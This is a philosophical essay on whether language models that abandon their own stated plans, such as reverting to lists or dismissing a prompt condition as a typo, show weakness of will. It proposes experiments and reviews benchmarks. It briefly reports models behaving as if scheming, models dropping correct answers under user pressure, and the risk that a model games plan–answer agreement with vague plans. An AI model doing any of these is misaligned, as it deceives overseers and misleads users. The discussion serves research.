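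## When reverting counts as over-hasty revision

Comparing plans with answers would tell us how often a model plans one thing and does another, but not whether it was weak-willed. On Holton's definition, the cycling answer shows weakness of will if four things are true:

1. The model formed a resolution to answer in paragraphs.
2. It revised that resolution.
3. The pull of its trained default caused the revision.
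4. The revision was unreasonable.

If the definition and all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. But each premise can fail independently, and most of the reversions that researchers have recorded don't meet the first one, because the model took in an instruction without clearly planning anything.

### Testing the premises

A plan doesn't need reasons behind it to be a resolution. According to Ginet, Holton thinks people often choose without judging their choice to be best, because they are indifferent or have no time to work out which option is best. So a model that writes "I will answer in plain paragraphs" without giving a reason may still have made a decision.

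It is less clear that the sentence *is* the decision. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton considers treating a resolution as an act, something like a promise to oneself. The model would then have its resolution as soon as it wrote the sentence. But Holton offers this idea on behalf of rivals who explain all action by beliefs and desires. On his own view, a resolution can move someone to act even after the desire behind it has gone. A model meets that standard only if the plan, or an accompanying state, passes the four tests for a resolution.

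A list doesn't show that the model revised its plan, either. A smoker can light up in disgust while still intending to quit, and a model might write three bullet points, then apologize and go back to paragraphs. But the text after the hyphen is weak evidence, since one bullet point makes the next more likely whether or not the model has kept its plan. Removing the plan and rerunning the forward pass that produced the hyphen, as in the test for synchronic conflict, would tell us more.

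Random error is an alternative to the cause that the premise assumes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to list the first moves of a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. The prompt told them to write each move's number in binary and move the disc that matches the position of the last 1, counting from the right. (Twelve is 1100, so the twelfth move is the third-smallest disc.) The models didn't have to work out the solution themselves, but they still failed on longer lists of moves, in the way one would expect if small random errors were accumulating. Moving the wrong disc isn't a return to any habit, and the same may be true of some lapses in format.

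A model that has lost its plan for any reason will fall back on its default format, so the cycling answer's lapse into a list doesn't show that the default made the plan fail. A better test is whether a stronger default makes the plan fail sooner. We could keep the plan and the length of the trace fixed, and compare a question that models usually answer with a list to one that they usually answer in prose. We would have to measure how much influence the plan has left rather than count the lists, because a model that drops its plan on the second question would still answer in prose.

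Whether the revision was unreasonable depends partly on where the plan came from. Holton discusses two people who agree to exchange favours, where one has to go first. Once the first has done her part, the second gains nothing by doing his. We still expect him to do it without reconsidering, unless something far more important comes up. Holton says that if he does reconsider, he has had "one thought too many", even if he decides to comply. A model that has agreed to follow a user's request is in a somewhat similar position. The fact that lists are easy to read is no reason for it to reconsider its plan, since the user presumably knew that when asking for paragraphs.

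Sometimes the original plan was a mistake. In lecture notes, Holton (*Strength of Will*, 2009) gives two versions of a principle about this. The weak version is that I shouldn't form an intention if I believe that, when the time comes, I ought to reconsider and revise it. The strong version is that I shouldn't form it if I believe only that revising it would be right *if* I reconsidered. The strong version looks too strict, because it would forbid a smoker from resolving not to smoke today's cigarette whenever smoking it would seem reasonable on reflection. But even the weak version counts against a model's plan to compare twelve tyres by price, width and weight in prose when nobody asked for prose. If the model later switches to a table, it has corrected a bad plan.

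### Five ways to end up with a list

At least five different histories could have produced the list in the cycling answer. The table gives Holton's verdict on each and the experimental result that would identify it. In every experiment, we would delete the user's request once the model has written its plan, because otherwise the request might produce the effect we attribute to the plan.

| What happened | Weakness of will? | What an experiment would find |
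|---|---|---|
| The model never formed a plan that guided it | No, because there was no resolution | Changing "plain paragraphs" to "a bulleted list" in the trace makes no difference to the answer, even early on |
| The plan lost its influence unnoticed | No, this is closer to forgetting | The same change affects the opening paragraphs but not the later hyphen, and a reminder restores the prose |
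| The plan still had influence, and the model broke it silently | Yes for Dodd, no for Holton | Deleting the plan just before the hyphen makes the hyphen even more likely |
| The model reopened the plan and explained it away | Yes, if the default prompted the explanation | Cutting the sentence that reopens the plan restores the prose, and the explanation appears less often when the default is weaker |
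| The model dropped the plan for a good reason | No | Removing the reason restores the prose, and a weaker default makes no difference |

If the model never writes a plan, we would have to look for an unwritten one by changing the internal state that seems to carry it. If that change also makes no difference, the model had no resolution to break.

A plan that fades is like a run that someone forgets to go on. She hasn't given in to anything, though we might blame her for not setting an alarm. Holton mentions evidence that resolutions work far better when people also decide when and how they will act. "I will start every new line with a word, not a hyphen" might outlast "I will answer in plain paragraphs" because each new line would be a reminder, and this would be easy to test.

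The silent violation needs to be divided further, because Dodd's view fits only some of the runs in that row. If the hyphen had a 5% chance and the sampling software drew it, another draw would probably have given a paragraph. That is hard to attribute to weakness of will, since the disgusted smoker lights the cigarette on purpose. A pass is closer to the smoker's case when the plan still lowers the hyphen's probability but the default outweighs it, so that most draws from that point give a list.

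The last two rows can look identical in the trace, because in both the model reconsiders its plan, gives a reason and drops the plan. A model that planned to use only paragraphs might write, "Wait, a list would be clearer, and clarity is what the user wants," and talk itself out of the plan. Or it might notice that the user's message ends by asking for a packing list to tick off, which it had overlooked when planning. To tell the two cases apart, we have to vary the reason and the default separately.

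### A condition that looks like a typo

The hardest case to classify this way is from Jang and colleagues, whose model took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo and solved the classic puzzle. To give the argument its strongest form, suppose the model had first written, "I will treat this as a new puzzle." It would then have had a plan and revised it. Would it have revised the plan for a bad reason, or for no reason except habit?

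Holton's smoker who came to believe that cigarettes were harmless was weak-willed only if his craving produced the belief. Similarly, to judge whether the model was weak-willed, we need to know what produced its belief that there was a typo, not only that the belief was false.

Prompts do contain typos, and "not" is one letter away from "now". A model that never allowed for typos would often be useless. But someone who wanted the ordinary puzzle would have little reason to say what kind of puzzle it was. Some invented figures show how these considerations balance. Suppose a million users send a puzzle about discs and pegs, and 99% of them want the classic one. If one in 10,000 of those users writes the sentence by accident, there would be 99 typos. If one in ten of the others writes it on purpose, there would be 1,000 sincere instructions, and the typo reading would be right only 9% of the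 time. But if 99.9% of the users wanted the classic puzzle, there would be about 100 of each, and the typo reading would be right about half the time.

This makes the case harder than the smoker's. A craving is no evidence that cigarettes are harmless. But the classic puzzle is common in the model's training data, which both creates the temptation to revert to it and provides some evidence that the user made a slip.

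We could still look for rationalisation by taking the excuse away. Jang and colleagues did something like this when they told Qwen3-32B that the text of their mathematics problems had no typing errors, and most runs that had registered the condition still went wrong. They don't report what reasons those runs gave. If models that can no longer blame a typo call the wording ambiguous or the condition trivial, and reach the familiar solution just as often, their conclusion doesn't depend on their reasons. If they mostly solve the new puzzle, the belief in a typo had led them to the familiar solution, and the original run resulted from a mistake about the user rather than weakness of will.

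### Revising too readily, and not readily enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that "weakness of will" suggests a character trait, although philosophers have mostly written about individual actions. Holton defines it as a single unreasonable revision of a resolution, but he also describes a weak-willed person as over-ready to abandon resolutions, which is a disposition. One list can't show that a model has this disposition, especially when the same prompt might produce a list in one run and prose in the next.

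Frequent revision isn't enough either, because the model may have met many good reasons to revise. We need two rates: how often the model drops a plan when it has a good reason, and how often it does so when it has none. In half of the tasks, a later line of the prompt could ask for a packing list. In the other half, a line of the same length could remark that many people enjoy lists. Here are invented results for two models:

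| | Drops the plan with a good reason | Drops the plan without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | 5% |

Model A nearly always drops a plan when there is good reason to, but it also abandons almost a third of the plans it should keep, which suggests weakness of will. Model B's results suggest stubbornness, since it rarely gives up a plan it should keep but sticks to four out of five that it should drop.

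Judging dropped plans one at a time would not reveal this difference. Suppose each model makes 2,000 plans, and a good reason to drop the plan turns up in only 100 cases. Model A drops 90 of those plans and 570 of the others, so 86% of its revisions have no good reason. Model B drops 20 of those plans and 95 of the others, so 83% of its revisions have no good reason. Someone reading each model's dropped plans would think the two models about equally bad.

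Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how ready they are to respond to either. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, then

sensitivity = z(rate with a reason) − z(rate without)

reluctance = −½ [z(rate with a reason) + z(rate without)]

Model A, the weak-willed model, has a sensitivity of 1.81 and a reluctance of −0.38, while Model B has 0.80 and 1.24. Model A is therefore better at judging reasons, but its low reluctance means it revises too readily.

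Whether a model drops its plans too readily depends on the work. When good reasons to drop a plan are as rare as in the example, Model A makes 580 mistakes in 2,000 plans and Model B makes 175. If half of the plans deserved to be dropped, Model A would make 400 mistakes and Model B 850. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Holton's defence of resolve is practical, so on his own terms the same two rates might be a fault in a model that formats letters and a virtue in one that checks proofs.

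A third set of tasks would help distinguish weakness from carelessness. The model could plan something that doesn't go against any habit, such as calling the bicycle "the bike" throughout. If Model A also dropped that plan 30% of the time, temptation would explain little of its 30% rate on lists.

The closest existing measurement is of how often models abandon correct answers, rather than plans, under pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three models in six languages. The Llama model gave up a correct answer in 23 to 32% of trials, and the GPT model in 17 to 19%. These percentages include trials where the model had no correct answer to give up. The GPT model kept its correct answer in another 60 to 61% of trials, so it gave up a correct answer in nearly a quarter of the trials where it had one. For all three models, repeating the challenge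 was the least effective form of pressure.

This gives something like the rate of revision without a good reason, though an answer to a question isn't a resolution. The other rate is missing. In another 41 to 42% of trials, Llama deferred to the user when it didn't know the answer. Whether that was reasonable depends on if the user had given it any reason to defer.

### The Akrasia Benchmark

In December 2025, *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) introduced the Akrasia Benchmark, an attempt to measure weakness of will in models directly. It has 132 questions with definite answers, covering facts such as the capital of France, sums, and common misconceptions. Each question comes in four versions. The baseline is the plain question, and the synonym version rewords it. The temporal version repeats it after about 250 tokens of filler. The temptation version adds pressure towards a wrong answer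 by saying that many people believe it, offering it as a multiple-choice option, or asking something like "It's not Paris, is it?"

Yang counts only the questions that a model gets right at baseline, and reports the share that it still gets right in each other version. These are the results when the models always took the most probable token:

| Model | Reworded | After filler | "Many people say" | Decoy option | Negative question |
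|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Rewording and filler made almost no difference under any method of choosing tokens. With the three temptations combined, consistency ranged from 0.83 to 0.97, and the largest gap between the temptation and neutral versions was 0.16, for Llama with more random sampling. In one setting, Yang drew five answers and ranked them by agreement with the baseline, which should hide most random errors. Llama still reached only 0.88, so most of its errors were not due to chance in sampling.

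Yang concludes that temptation sways models in a way that noise and distraction can't explain. That seems right, but "temptation" covers very different things. Only one of them, the claim that many people believe a wrong answer, resembles social pressure, and it had no effect on these models. Decoys and negative questions caused the errors. In English, "no" is an ambiguous reply to "It's not Paris, is it?", so some of those errors may be misunderstandings. Across models from 1 to 405 billion weights, larger ones resisted social pressure better but did slightly worse on negative questions, and Yang suspects they read too much into them. Yang also calls the method far too simple and the questions too easy.

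A contradiction between two of these answers doesn't show a dropped resolution. "Paris" reports what the model takes to be true. It isn't a plan, and the model didn't form it to resist an inclination to say "London". Yang asks the questions in sequence but doesn't say whether the model can see its earlier answers. If it can't, the baseline and later runs share only the same fixed weights, and the model has nothing to revise. The benchmark also falls short as a test of akrasia in Davidson's sense, because it lacks the main element, a judgment the agent holds *while* acting against it.

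The same problem affects Yang's other evidence. Yang asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered, and all said it was not. In research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, some of these models had behaved as if they were scheming, which OpenAI defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Yang takes this mismatch as strong evidence of akrasia. But several models said only that scheming is *rarely* or *generally* not best, and some listed exceptions, such as protecting a witness. A person who thinks lying is rarely right doesn't contradict herself by telling a lie. To find akrasia, we would need the model's judgment about that particular act at the time it acted.

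The design could be adapted by having the model write a plan that goes against one of its defaults. The plan would stay in view, unchanged, while later prompts varied the temptation. Yang's neutral versions would make good controls.

### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

Agolli (2026) takes up the related question for beliefs in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, defining epistemic akrasia as believing something while also believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify it. In the paper's example, an AI agent correctly works out that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, without finding any error, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning but still believes the flaw exists.

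Holton's weak-willed agent abandons its resolutions too easily. Agolli's agent has almost the reverse problem, because it keeps a conclusion that it judges unjustified, and the surprising claim is that it may be right to do so. The obvious rule for a self-correcting system is a veto, under which the agent drops any conclusion it judges unjustified. The best defence of the veto is that an agent usually can't tell good warnings from misleading ones, so if most are good, it should follow them all.

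Agolli replies with a worked example. An agent has received 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate and 100 misleading. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores +1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. Obeying every warning scores 0, and ignoring every warning scores −800. Suppose the process for selecting which conclusions to keep has access to an internal signal, present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal retains 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones, for a score of +50.

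The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning can't use this signal, but it has its own cue. Giving it a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37, even though it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. It objects to 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and the veto would discard all 101, including 57 that are well-founded. An assessor that is reliable overall can still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees, because those cases are not a random sample.

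The objections are still useful, since only one of the 39 conclusions that the assessor approves is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101 it rejects. The agent therefore does best to keep the disputed conclusions but check them before reporting them. Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority, which says that the agent should scrutinize a conclusion that is assessed negatively, but should be required to withdraw it only if there is evidence that withdrawing such conclusions improves its judgment.

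This argument applies only to an agent whose assessment lacks information that its other processes use. Agolli cites a 2025 experiment in which a classifier reading a model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model itself scored 0.74. But the argument needs a signal that tracks sound reasoning, not just correct answers, and Agolli grants that no study has yet found a system that fits the argument's description.

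The paper helps us think about weakness of will in two ways. First, Agolli's agent differs from a stubborn one in its sensitivity across cases, since it gives up most of its bad conclusions and keeps most of its good ones. The two revision rates provide the same kind of evidence. Second, the point about selection also applies to a model's plans. Even if nearly all the plans are sound, the few the model departs from may be mostly bad, so we can't infer from the general quality of the plans that a departure was unreasonable.

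It also warns against the easy remedy of rewarding a model whenever its answer matches its plan. As with conclusions and assessments, a model can achieve agreement by making either the answer or the plan worse, for example by writing plans so vague that any answer would fit them.

Agolli is stricter than Yang about what counts as a conflict. If a model makes a claim and then, under a different prompt, says its analysis doesn't support that claim, this alone doesn't justify attributing akrasia. Both states must affect what the agent does next. Agolli suggests changing the internal signal while leaving the warning alone, then changing the warning while leaving the signal alone. If the first change affects only what the agent keeps, and the second affects only its assessment, the agent probably has two attitudes rather than one that it expresses inconsistently. A model that gives up its belief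 when a user pushes back isn't epistemically akratic, because it no longer holds the belief.

### Can a trained default be an inclination?

Resolutions defeat inclinations, and we naturally think of an inclination as something felt. A model's tendency to write lists may be only a fact about probabilities. If so, it can't tempt the model, and the premise that the default's pull caused the revision is false in every case.

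Holton's account weakens this objection because it already covers resolutions against automatic behaviour, and his definition mentions inclinations in general as well as desires. Haas, in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, goes further and proposes replacing the everyday notion of desire with technical notions of reward and value. Those notions may not fit models, even though developers use rewards to train them. A reward that shaped the weights months ago isn't a value the model assigns to a list now, and a habit can persist after losing any value it once had.

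A better reply distinguishes habit from temptation. Someone who has moved house and absent-mindedly drives to the old address is acting out of habit, without being tempted. Temptation also affects how a person thinks about the question, as when a smoker begins to find the case for quitting less convincing. A default would act like an inclination in this fuller sense if a stronger default led the model to produce more arguments for lists, or to accept weaker ones. The objection is therefore probably right about a hyphen that simply appears, but much less secure when a model explains away its instructions.

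### Does anyone persist from the plan to the list?

Weakness of will seems to require that the same agent makes the resolution and gives in. But it isn't obvious that the passes that produced the plan belong to the same agent as the pass that produced the hyphen. Perhaps one process produced the plan and a separate, later process didn't follow it.

A milder form of this puzzle arises for people. Ainslie's theory of self-control treats a person as a collection of time-slices that may compete with each other. Holton notes that Bratman criticises this picture and that others have rebuilt the theory without it, but nobody in the dispute concludes that weakness of will is impossible. The time-slices need some connection that lets an earlier decision bind a later choice. A model's passes have the same weights and share a key-value cache, and Mouseli and Moayedi found that what a model writes can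 determine what it does next.

However, the models followed swapped reasoning almost as readily as their own. If a model would carry out any plan that appears in its trace, the plan seems to belong to the text more than to the model. But a person with a perfectly convincing false memory of making a resolution might also keep it, and we wouldn't conclude that she has no resolutions. It would be more worrying if models kept following a planted plan despite having good evidence that it wasn't theirs.

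Agolli helpfully separates the question of akrasia from the design problem. Whether the conflict is akrasia in the strict sense depends on whether the conflicting states belong to one agent, but the design problem remains even if they are only the outputs of two processes. Likewise, the two revision rates would be worth measuring even if no agent persists over time. A sceptic could accept all the measurements and call the result poor control instead of weakness of will.

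### Could dilution explain everything?

The simplest explanation of reversion is that the plan gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows, until the model returns to its default behavior. If this explains every case, the concept of a resolution adds nothing to our understanding of reversion.

Yang found that 250 tokens of filler changed almost no answers, while a few tempting words changed many. This is weak evidence against dilution because Yang repeated the question after the filler, so the model didn't have to rely on anything that came before it. A fairer test would vary the length of the trace and the strength of the default separately. If dilution is the only cause, the plan should lose influence at the same rate whatever the default is. A faster loss against a strong default would mean that something besides distance also weakens the plan.

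Even where dilution is part of the cause, it doesn't automatically excuse the model. Tired people break all sorts of resolutions, but Holton doesn't say that a tired smoker who gives in has shown no weakness of will. Tiredness explains why the smoker gave in, and dilution might similarly explain why a model reverts, by weakening every plan at once so that the strongest defaults override them. If the model follows the default only because the plan is gone, however, the comparison fails, and the model is more like someone who forgot their resolution.

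Dilution can't easily explain a trace in which the model discusses the condition it sets aside. The model had to draw on the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" to dismiss it as a typo. The instruction was therefore reaching the passes in which the model overruled it, so something else has to explain what the model did next.
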